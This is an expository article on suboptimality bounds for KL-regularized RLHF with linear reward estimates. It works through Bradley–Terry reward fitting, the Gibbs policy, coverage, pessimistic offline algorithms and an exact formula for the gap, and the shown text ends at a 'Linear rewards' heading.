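# Suboptimality Bounds for KL-Regularized RLHF with Linear Reward Estimates

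## What is the problem, and what does a reader need to know first?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a numerical reward to those comparisons, then train the model to write responses that earn a high reward. During training they also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, using a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI built ChatGPT with this method, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe it as a central framework for aligning language models.

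The fitted reward is only an estimate, because labellers disagree and make mistakes, and even a large set of comparisons covers few of the responses a model could write. A model trained on this estimate will usually do worse than the best model for the true reward. A suboptimality bound is a theorem that limits this shortfall in terms of the number of comparisons, the kind of responses compared, and the strength of the KL penalty. Most of the theory starts with rewards that are linear in known features, because the statistics of estimating such rewards are well understood.

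### From comparisons to a trained model

Theorists treat a language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a to prompt x. Training starts from a reference model π0, usually a pretrained model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. In it, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the GPT-4 answer. In the reward-fitting step, this comparison is one row of data, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label. A good fit gives the Ramaphosa answer the higher reward. In the policy-optimization step, engineers use the fitted reward to make a language model more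 likely to give answers of that kind, both on this prompt and on others that no labeller saw. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps.

The usual mathematical setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one action per episode. Each episode consists of a prompt sampled from a fixed distribution d0 and one complete response sampled from the policy.

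### Fitting the reward

The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r* be the true reward. The probability that a person prefers response a1 to response a2 is

P(a1 ≻ a2 | x) = σ(r*(x,a1) − r*(x,a2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A reward difference of 2 gives the better response about 88% of them.

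This formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons could reveal the shift. The shift does not affect the trained model either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) proved that two rewards that differ by a function of the prompt alone produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The reward error Δ, the estimated reward minus the true one, therefore matters only up to such shifts.

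A linear reward has the form

r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩,

where φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers that describe the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights. In a language model φ typically comes from the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The features may depend on the text in any way at all, so linearity restricts less than it seems to. It does require that someone fix the features before fitting. Engineers normally train the whole network during reward fitting; Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, froze everything except the last layer to make the analysis tractable, and much of the later work has kept that simplification.

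For comparison number i, let z_i be the features of one response minus the features of the other. The Bradley–Terry probability is then σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩), and maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable, becomes ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The estimate θ̂ ranges over weights of length at most B. If the features are scaled so that no difference vector is longer than 1, the rewards of two responses to one prompt never differ by more than B. (Some authors bound the length of φ itself by 1. Reward differences can then reach 2B, which is why Zhu and colleagues have B in the constant of one theorem and 2B in another.)

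How accurate θ̂ is depends on the directions in which the compared responses differed. The feature-difference covariance matrix records them:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

This matrix defines a way to measure an error vector v, namely ‖v‖²_Σ = vᵀ Σ_D v. The expression equals the average of ⟨v, z_i⟩² over the dataset. With v = θ̂ − θ*, where θ* holds the true weights, it is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on the pairs that people actually compared. Zhu and colleagues, building on earlier work on ranking and on bandits, showed that with probability at least 1 − δ

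‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^−B)

and C is a universal constant. This form needs an invertible Σ_D. Otherwise one adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ_D and a term λB² under the root.

The dependence on d and n is the usual one in regression. The factor 1/γ comes from the shape of σ, whose slope at z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^−z). This slope is 1/4 at zero and falls exponentially as the reward difference grows, and γ is its smallest value over the permitted range. Where the curve is flat, even a sizeable change in reward barely changes the probability of a vote. Suppose that two good answers beat a poor one by reward margins of 5 and 6. Labellers will prefer them to the poor answer 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling the good answers apart would take a great many such votes. If labellers compared the two good answers directly, they would prefer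 the better one 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain this using Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information an observation gives about a parameter. A comparison contributes σ(1 − σ) z zᵀ, which almost vanishes when the outcome is nearly certain. The factor σ(1 − σ) is about 38 times smaller at a margin of 5 than at a margin of zero.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. With 4,096 features, B = 1 and 95% confidence, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 only after about 11 million comparisons. With B = 5, it requires nearly 10 billion. These worst-case guarantees are poor forecasts of the actual error, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error scales. For large n, the covariance of θ̂ approaches the inverse of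 the Fisher information divided by n, and the error then carries a factor of at most 1/√γ instead of 1/γ. Zhu and colleagues also expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a surface of much lower dimension than d.

Many later papers avoid the exponential factor by assuming a small reward range. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, keep rewards between 0 and 1, where the slope is always at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, so γ is just a constant. This assumption is hard to defend for questions with one right answer, because labellers will choose that answer almost every time, which implies a large reward gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, address that case for a learner that can choose which responses to compare. Their algorithm compares responses from its current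 policy with responses from a recent version of that policy, so that neither is preferred almost every time, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range.

### The regularized objective and the Gibbs policy

Without a penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the fitted reward. The regularized objective is

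J(π) = E_x [ E_π r*(x,a) − β · KL(π ‖ π0) ], with KL(π ‖ π0) = E_π log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)).

Here E_x averages over prompts and E_π over responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π0. Engineers do not know r*, so they maximize the same expression with the estimate r̂ instead.

The maximizer has a closed form for any reward r. Fix a prompt and define

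π_r(a|x) = π0(a|x) · e^(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_a π0(a|x) · e^(r(x,a)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for the single prompt produces

E_π r(x,a) − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the unique maximizer. It is called the Gibbs policy, after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics. Adding a prompt-dependent shift b(x) to the reward does not change π_r, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

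Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged formula to merge the two steps of RLHF. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β log(π/π0) and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The unknown Z(x) cancels because the likelihood depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

To see what β does, suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives the Zuma answer probability 0.6 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.4, and the Ramaphosa answer's true reward is higher by 2. The Gibbs policy gives the Ramaphosa answer probability 0.97 at β = 0.5, 0.83 at β = 1, and 0.45 at β = 10, which is close to the reference model's 0.4.

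### Two measures of loss

Let π* be the Gibbs policy for the true reward and π̂ the one for the estimate. The regularized gap is J(π*) − J(π̂). The calculation above, with r = r*, turns it into

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · E_x KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

By this identity, getting within ε of the best objective value means learning the distribution π* to within ε/β in KL divergence. The faster bounds depend on this divergence shrinking with the square of the reward error when the error is small. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version of the identity for problems with many successive decisions.

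The true-reward gap is the expected true reward of a comparison policy minus that of π̂, with no KL penalty included. Its value depends on which comparison policy is used. In the example with β = 1 and a true reward difference of 2, three estimates of that difference give the following results.

| Estimated difference | Probability of the better answer | Regularized gap | True-reward gap against π* | True-reward gap against always giving the better answer |
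|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.14 |

With a perfect estimate, the regularized gap is zero, but the expected true reward is still 0.34 below the maximum because the penalty keeps some probability on the worse answer. An estimate that exaggerates the difference between the answers produces a policy with more true reward than π*, but its regularized gap is positive because the added divergence penalty outweighs the gain in reward. True reward rises here only because the exaggeration favours the right answer.

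Published theorems differ in which gap they bound. Zhu and colleagues compare true reward with that of the single best response, with no KL term. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, include the KL penalty in the target and bound the regularized gap. The polynomial guarantee for large reward ranges applies to training on the regularized objective and scoring on true reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes the common practical goal of competing with the regularized policy on unregularized cost alone. A guarantee for one gap does not carry over to the other without further argument.

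### Coverage

The error bound for θ̂ concerns average error on pairs like those in the data, whereas the trained policy may favour quite different responses. For a new pair with feature difference z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨θ̂ − θ*, z⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(zᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ z).

The last factor measures how poorly the data cover the direction z. Suppose the reward has two features, accuracy and length, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them, the responses differ only in accuracy, z = (1, 0), and in the other 10 they differ only in length, z = (0, 1). Then Σ_D has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bound confines the error θ̂ − θ* to an ellipse around zero that is about ten times as long in the length direction as in the accuracy direction, so the estimated weight may be close to the true one for accuracy but far from it for length. Without the ten length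 comparisons, the ellipse becomes an infinite strip, and only the limit B constrains the length weight.

Whether this causes problems depends on the policy. The estimate is still good for a policy that changes only the accuracy of responses. But if the estimate overrates length, the Gibbs policy will shift towards long responses, and the exponential in its formula amplifies the mistake when β is small. Coverage refers to how well the data-collecting policy represents the responses, or feature directions, that another policy uses.

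The data need not cover directions in which responses never differ. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The data contain no information about the first weight, but that weight cannot affect the choice between the responses because they share the first coordinate. One should therefore judge coverage on feature differences, or on features measured from a common reference point.

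Collecting more data from the same policy does not help if that policy never produces some of the responses that π* would produce. Xiong and colleagues showed this for DPO: even with infinitely many comparisons, the training loss does not constrain how the fitted policy treats the missing responses. To recover π* in general, they require the ratio of π*(a|x) to the data-collecting policy's probability of a given x to stay finite for every response. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker kind of condition that takes advantage of shared features. It limits the squared reward error at any one response relative to the average squared error on the data.

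### Data settings, assumptions and notation

In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed dataset of comparisons and cannot request more. In the online setting, the learner starts without data, generates responses from its current policy, and asks people to compare them. The hybrid setting combines a fixed dataset with later rounds of new comparisons. Industrial practice is often hybrid. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture as new ones arrived. The settings call for different coverage assumptions because a learner that can request comparisons can collect some of the data its initial dataset lacks.

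Most of the results rely on two assumptions. The first is realizability, which means that the true reward r* belongs to the class from which the learner picks its estimate. In the linear case, some θ* reproduces r* exactly. Combined with the Bradley–Terry model, realizability also implies that all labellers share one reward, but Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators differ in values, expertise and care. The second assumption is a policy oracle, an idealized procedure that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any reward. For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x) by summing over every possible response, so engineers approximate the Gibbs policy. They use reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), or rejection sampling, which draws many candidates from the reference model and keeps some based on their reward. Bounds that assume the oracle therefore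 account for errors in the reward but not in the optimization.

A more technical condition is that the reference model π0 gives every response positive probability. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) state this explicitly in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. Without it, a policy that gives even a tiny probability to a response π0 never produces would incur an infinite KL penalty.

Throughout, β denotes the KL coefficient. The papers do not agree on a symbol, and the letter η causes the most trouble.

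| Work | What it writes for β | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | η | β is the weight on a penalty for uncertainty |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1/η | a larger η means a weaker KL penalty |
| Wang and colleagues | 1/η | a larger η means a weaker KL penalty |
| Liu and colleagues | τ | η is the vector of reward weights, here θ |
| Liu | β | γ is a discount factor, not the slope of σ |

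Zhao and colleagues write a sample size as η/ε, which is 1/(βε) in the notation used here. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues, η/ε would mean β/ε, which increases with the strength of the penalty instead of decreasing. Xiong and colleagues also scale the covariance matrix differently, defining it as a sum over comparisons plus λ times the identity. Their error bound therefore has no n in the denominator, and it agrees with the one above once both sides are divided by √n and λ is rescaled.

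## How does reward error become policy loss in the first, slower bounds?

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues proved some of the earliest bounds on the regularized gap. Their bounds shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset, so reaching a gap of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε². The proof begins with an exact formula for the gap and loses accuracy only when it replaces parts of that formula with simpler upper bounds.

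### Splitting the gap

Let Ĵ be the regularized objective with the estimate r̂ in place of r*. Both objectives charge the same KL penalty, so they differ only by the average reward error:

J(π) = Ĵ(π) − E_π Δ, where Δ = r̂ − r*.

(From here on, E_π averages over prompts as well as responses.) Subtracting this equation for the learned policy π̂ from the same equation for a comparison policy π gives

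J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂).

If π̂ is the Gibbs policy for r̂, it maximizes Ĵ, so the difference Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂) cannot be positive. The derivation of the Gibbs policy also gives its exact size, because any other policy π falls short of the maximum by β · E_x KL(π ‖ π̂). Therefore

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β · E_x KL(π ‖ π̂).

When π = π*, the left side is the regularized gap. On the right, the comparison-policy error E_π[r* − r̂] measures how far the estimate underrates π's responses, and the learned-policy error E_π̂[r̂ − r*] measures how far it overrates π̂'s responses. The KL term can only reduce the right side.

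In the earlier example of two answers about the South African president, with β = 1, suppose the true rewards are 2 for Ramaphosa and 0 for Zuma, while r̂ assigns them 1 and 0. Then π* gives the Ramaphosa answer probability 0.83 and π̂ gives it 0.64. The comparison-policy error is 0.83, the learned-policy error is −0.64, and the KL term is −0.09. They add up to 0.10, the gap found earlier for an estimated reward difference of 1.

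### Why the learned-policy error is hard to control

When the comparison policy does not depend on the data, its error is an average of Δ over a fixed distribution, so standard statistical methods apply. The learned policy's error is harder to bound because the same comparisons determine both r̂ and π̂, and π̂ gives more probability to responses with high estimates, many of which are overestimates.

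Suppose 100 responses are equally good, the reference model chooses among them uniformly, and each reward estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The average error over all 100 responses is typically about 0.01 in size, but the average under the Gibbs policy with β = 0.1 is about +0.1. For a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimate, the error is about +0.25 on average.

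For linear rewards, the previous section's bound on θ̂ − θ* handles the statistical dependence because it holds for all feature directions at once. But applying it to the learned-policy error introduces a coverage factor for π̂, and π̂ may favour directions for which the data contain few comparisons. Without further measures, we would have to assume good coverage of every policy the algorithm might produce.

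Zhu and colleagues had already shown that the plain estimate can perform badly when the policy has no KL penalty and chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Their example has one prompt, four responses, and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

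Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a1 and a2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one, between a2 and a3, is the only evidence about the first feature. Although a2 is worse than a3, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If a2 wins and n is large, the fitted first weight will almost certainly be positive, and the policy will choose a1 or a2, each of which earns at least 1 less than a4. More comparisons of a1 with a2 don't correct this mistake, and Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

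A KL penalty reduces this failure but does not remove it. With a uniform reference model, β = 1, and weights of length at most 2 (as in the original example), a misleading vote leads the Gibbs policy to give a1 and a2 a combined probability of about 80% when n is large, compared with 27% under π*.

The example is extreme because the dataset never contains a second comparison of a2 with a3. If such comparisons made up a fixed share of a growing dataset, the plain estimate would eventually succeed. But rarely seen responses can also cause failures in less contrived settings. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies KL-regularized problems with many successive decisions and data collected by the reference policy. In these problems, the plain estimate can fail when β is small and many actions are rarely seen, while a pessimistic estimate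 does not.

### Pessimism and the offline algorithm

Pessimism means lowering the estimated reward where data are scarce. If the lowered estimate never exceeds the true reward, the learned-policy error cannot be positive, whatever policy the algorithm produces. We then need to bound only the comparison-policy error, so the data need to cover only the comparison policy. For π = π*, this requirement is called single-policy concentrability.

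The earlier error bound for θ̂ determines the size of the reduction. Let R_n = (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) be the right-hand side of that bound, and let ‖v‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(vᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ v) be the coverage factor. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before, the reward error along a feature direction v is at most R_n · ‖v‖_{Σ⁻¹}, which is used as the penalty. If Σ_D is not invertible, both factors include the same small correction λ as before.

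Offline GSHF (Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback), the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, first fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood and then applies one of two penalties. Both penalties use features measured relative to a reference vector ν.

The whole-policy penalty (their Option I) depends on the average features of a policy. The algorithm outputs the policy that maximizes

E_π r̂(x,a) − R_n · ‖E_π φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹} − β · E_x KL(π ‖ π0).

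The per-response penalty (Option II) lowers the reward of each response separately, to

r̃(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − R_n · ‖φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹},

and the algorithm outputs the Gibbs policy for r̃.

Theorem 1 of Xiong and colleagues gives a guarantee for each version, against any comparison policy π in their class, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the whole-policy penalty,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2R_n · ‖E_π φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

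For the per-response penalty,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2R_n · E_π ‖φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹} − β · E_x KL(π ‖ π̂).

The per-response bound follows from the three-term formula with r̃ as the estimate. Relative to ν, the fitted reward is too high by at most the penalty. The algorithm subtracts the penalty, so r̃ is never too high and the learned-policy error is at most zero. In the comparison-policy error, the fitted reward may already be too low by as much as the penalty, so after the subtraction r̃ may be too low by up to twice the penalty, which produces the factor of 2.

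The proof for the whole-policy penalty uses average features. Since π̂ maximizes the penalized objective, its value under that objective is at least that of π. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the learned-policy error by the penalty on π̂, so the two cancel. This leaves the comparison-policy error plus the penalty on π, each at most R_n · ‖E_π φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

In the four-response example, pessimism works because the comparisons of a1 with a2 also provide information about a4. When ν equals the features of a3, a4 lies in the direction (0, 1, 0), the same direction in which a1 and a2 differ, so its penalty shrinks as 1/√n. The penalties of a1 and a2 do not shrink, because they also involve the direction (1, 0, 0), for which there is only one comparison. Zhu and colleagues proved that the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

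### Choosing the reference vector

Subtracting ν from all features lowers every reward by the same amount, ⟨θ, ν⟩, so the choice between responses is unchanged. But it changes the penalty, because a suitable ν removes the feature directions in which responses never differ. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Xiong and colleagues typically use the average features of an available policy such as π0.

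If ν is the average feature vector of π0, the whole-policy penalty on π0 is zero. Setting π = π0 in the theorem then gives J(π̂) ≥ J(π0), however poor the coverage. Because the KL penalty is zero for π0 and nonnegative for π̂, the expected true reward of π̂ is also at least as high as that of π0. Both guarantees hold whenever the error bound for θ̂ holds, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The per-response bound does not guarantee this, because the features of individual responses from π0 differ from their average, so those responses incur penalties.

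### Tighter bound or easier training

The whole-policy penalty gives the tighter bound because, by Jensen's inequality, the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms:

‖E_π φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹} ≤ E_π ‖φ(x,a) − ν‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The whole-policy and per-response penalties can differ greatly. In the earlier dataset with 990 comparisons on accuracy and 10 on length, Σ_D has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal. Suppose that, relative to ν, half the responses of π have features (0.5, 0.5) and the other half (0.5, −0.5). Their average is (0.5, 0), which has a coverage factor of about 0.5, while each individual response has a factor of about 5. An error in the length weight changes the estimated rewards of the long and short responses by equal and opposite amounts, so it has no effect on the average reward, but only the whole-policy penalty accounts for this cancellation.

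The per-response penalty can also grow with the number of features, d. The average of z_iᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ z_i over the compared pairs is exactly d. If the features of responses, measured from ν, vary as the feature differences in the data do, the average coverage factor per response can therefore be as large as √d, or 64 for 4,096 features. Even with the 11 million comparisons that guarantee R_n = 0.1 in the earlier calculation, the average per-response penalty could reach 6.4, although rewards in that calculation differ by at most 1. Anyone applying the method to a language model would have to use a much smaller penalty than the one in the theorem.

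The per-response penalty has a looser bound but is easier to use. It turns r̂ into an ordinary reward that engineers can pass to PPO without changing the algorithm. The whole-policy penalty depends on an average over all prompts and responses, so it does not assign a separate reward to each response.

Xiong and colleagues also derived a version of DPO with the per-response penalty. Write Γ(x,a) for the penalty. Solving the Gibbs formula for the unpenalized reward gives β log(π/π0) + Γ, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If labellers preferred response a_w to response a_l, the Bradley–Terry probability of that vote becomes

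σ( β log(π(a_w|x)/π0(a_w|x)) − β log(π(a_l|x)/π0(a_l|x)) + Γ(x,a_w) − Γ(x,a_l) ).

The penalties act as a margin that varies from pair to pair. When the preferred response is the more uncertain one, the margin accounts for part of the preference, so training shifts less probability towards that response.

Computing Γ is simple when the features are fixed, but harder when engineers train the whole reward network. Zhu and colleagues say their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case, and they point to heuristic approximations from offline reinforcement learning.

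### Where the 1/ε² comes from

Both bounds are linear in R_n, the bound on the parameter error, which shrinks as 1/√n. To turn them into a sample size, one needs coverage that does not deteriorate as the dataset grows. Let ν be the average feature vector of π0, and let v = E_π* φ(x,a) − ν be the shift in average features from π0 to π*. A sufficient condition, close to one that Xiong and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, is that for some constant c > 0

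uᵀ Σ_D u ≥ c · ⟨u, v⟩² for every weight error u.

In other words, a weight error that misjudges the value of moving from π0 to π* must also show up on the pairs that people compared. The coverage factor of v is then at most 1/√c. For the whole-policy penalty, the gap is at most 2R_n/√c, and setting this equal to ε gives

n = 4C² · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² c ε²).

Halving the target gap requires four times as many comparisons. The KL coefficient does not appear in this formula and can affect the result only by changing π* and therefore the shift v.

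A better dataset cannot make the bound shrink faster. The following argument adapts one by Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, to comparisons. The trace of Σ_D equals the average squared length of the feature differences, which is at most 1. No eigenvalue of Σ_D can exceed its trace, so every eigenvalue of Σ_D⁻¹ is at least 1. ‖v‖_{Σ⁻¹} is therefore at least the ordinary length ‖v‖, and the bound is at least 2R_n · ‖v‖. This lower limit shrinks only as 1/√n, unless π* and π0 have the same average features.

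The slow rate comes from the argument used to prove the bound, and the actual gap may be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace the rate to the KL term. The standard proof uses the fact that π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the estimated objective, but ignores the margin, which is β · E_x KL(π* ‖ π̂). The per-response theorem keeps this margin, but deriving a rate from R_n alone means dropping it, so the proof doesn't use the curvature that the KL penalty gives the objective.

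Dropping the KL term only partly explains why the standard bound is loose. In the two-answer example, the reward estimate was pessimistic: it was right about one answer and too low about the other. The standard argument keeps the comparison-policy error of 0.83 and discards both the KL term of −0.09 and the learned-policy error of −0.64. Restoring the KL term alone would still leave 0.74, but the actual gap is 0.10. If r̂ underrates the Ramaphosa answer by 0.1 instead of 1, the comparison-policy error falls to 0.083, while the gap falls to about 0.0007. An exact identity that keeps the terms together accounts for the gap's much faster decline.

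### Whether the slow rate is necessary

Without a KL penalty, the slow rate is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues proved that for every method there is a linear problem on which the loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ is the largest coverage factor allowed. Their upper bound for the pessimistic method depends on d, n and coverage in the same way.

With a KL penalty, the known lower bounds on the number of comparisons are weaker when the target gap ε is small. Zhao and colleagues (2025) proved a bound that scales as the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, these are 10,000 and 1,000,000, before multiplying by factors for coverage and the size of the reward class. When ε is well below β, these results don't show that 1/ε² comparisons are necessary.

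When β is very small, the objective is almost the plain expected reward, and the slow rate returns. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) locates the transition for S prompts and A possible responses, with noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Let C* be the largest permitted ratio of π*(a|x) to π0(a|x). While β is below √(S·A·C*/n), a suboptimality gap of that order is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed β, the slow rate therefore lasts until n reaches roughly S·A·C*/β².

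## Why does the reward error enter squared under a KL penalty?

The slow bound's proof limits the comparison-policy error and the learned-policy error separately. But the same error Δ appears in both and also makes π̂ differ from π*. A proof that uses this link gives the gap exactly, and for small errors the gap is proportional to Δ²/β.

### The gap of any policy

With r = r*, the derivation of the Gibbs policy splits J(π) into a term that is the same for every policy and the term −β · E_x KL(π ‖ π*), which is zero when π = π*. The identity given earlier for the gap of π̂ therefore holds for any policy π:

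J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_x KL(π ‖ π*).

That includes a policy that PPO has only partly optimized, one fitted by DPO, and the reference model. In the example of the South African president, with β = 1 and a true reward difference of 2, the reference model has a gap of 0.47. Training on an estimate that halves the difference reduces the gap to 0.10.

The identity is older than the literature on RLHF bounds. In *Sharp Sample Complexity*, Liu credits it to Nachum and colleagues (2017) and Mei and colleagues (2020). Liu states it for problems with many successive decisions, where the divergence is between distributions over whole trajectories. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) has a counterpart for KL-regularized games, in which the loss from not playing a best response is also a KL divergence.

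### How the two error terms combine

Now let π̂ be the Gibbs policy for the estimate r̂ = r* + Δ. Dividing its formula by the one for π* and taking logarithms gives

log(π̂(a|x)/π*(a|x)) = Δ(x,a)/β − c(x),

where c(x) does not depend on the response. Multiply both sides by β(π̂(a|x) − π*(a|x)) and sum over responses. The term with c(x) disappears because the probabilities of each policy add up to one. After averaging over prompts, what remains is

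E_π̂ Δ − E_π* Δ = β · E_x [ KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂) ].

The left side is the learned-policy error plus the comparison-policy error. The bracket on the right is the symmetrized KL divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The same relation holds for any two Gibbs distributions that share a reference distribution and β. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) uses an equality of this kind to study how well a randomized learning method performs on new data.

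In the presidential example, the two error terms were 0.83 and −0.64. They sum to 0.19, of which KL(π̂ ‖ π*) contributes 0.10 and KL(π* ‖ π̂) contributes 0.09. The three-term formula in the previous section subtracts the second divergence, leaving the gap of 0.10.

For one prompt, the left side can also be written as

Σ_a (π̂(a|x) − π*(a|x)) · Δ(x,a).

Each term multiplies the reward error at a response by the change in that response's probability. The reward error causes this change, which for small errors is proportional to Δ/β. The error therefore enters the product twice, once directly and once through the change in probability. If r̂ overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, no probability changes and the sum is zero, however large the overestimate. Bounding the two error terms separately loses this cancellation.

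### An exact formula for the gap

To find the size of the gap, increase the reward error gradually from zero to Δ. For t between 0 and 1, let p_t be the Gibbs policy for the reward r* + tΔ. Then p_0 is π* and p_1 is π̂. (The letter p avoids confusion with the reference model π0.)

As t increases, each probability changes at the rate

dp_t(a|x)/dt = (1/β) · p_t(a|x) · (Δ(x,a) − E_{p_t} Δ),

where the average is over responses to the prompt x. Responses that r̂ overrates by more than this average gain probability, and the others lose it. A smaller β makes the change faster.

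The regularized objective for one prompt is the average under p_t of r* − β log(p_t/π0). By the Gibbs formula, this expression equals a constant minus tΔ. The constant has no effect on the derivative of the objective, because the changes in probability sum to zero. Differentiating the logarithm also contributes nothing, for the same reason. The derivative is therefore −t times the sum of Δ(x,a) · dp_t(a|x)/dt, which gives

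dJ(p_t)/dt = −(t/β) · E_x Var_{p_t}(Δ).

Here Var_{p_t}(Δ) is the variance of the reward error among responses that p_t gives to one prompt. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 yields

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t · E_x Var_{p_t}(Δ) dt.

The factor t appears because π* maximizes J. The slope of J is zero at its maximum, so the first small step away from π* lowers J very little, and each further step lowers it more. A small reward error moves the policy a distance proportional to Δ/β. The loss is proportional to the square of that distance times the curvature of the KL penalty, which is β, so the loss is proportional to Δ²/β.

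If the variance hardly changes between π* and π̂, it can come out of the integral, and since ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ (1/(2β)) · E_x Var_π*(Δ).

Let w be the largest range of Δ over the responses to any one prompt. The ratio p_t(a|x)/π*(a|x) lies between e^(−w/β) and e^(w/β), so the variances under the two policies differ by at most a factor of e^(w/β). When w is a tenth of β, this factor is about 1.1 and the approximation is accurate.

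The exact formula also gives a bound for errors of any size. If the reward error Δ has range w, its variance is at most w²/4, so the gap is at most w²/(8β). This bound applies even to the reference model, which is the Gibbs policy for a reward of zero, so Δ = −r*. If true rewards differ by at most 1 and β = 10, the reference model is within 0.0125 of the optimum without any comparison data. Liu proved the corresponding bound for sequential problems, H³/(8β), where H is roughly the number of decisions that matter.

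### Linear rewards

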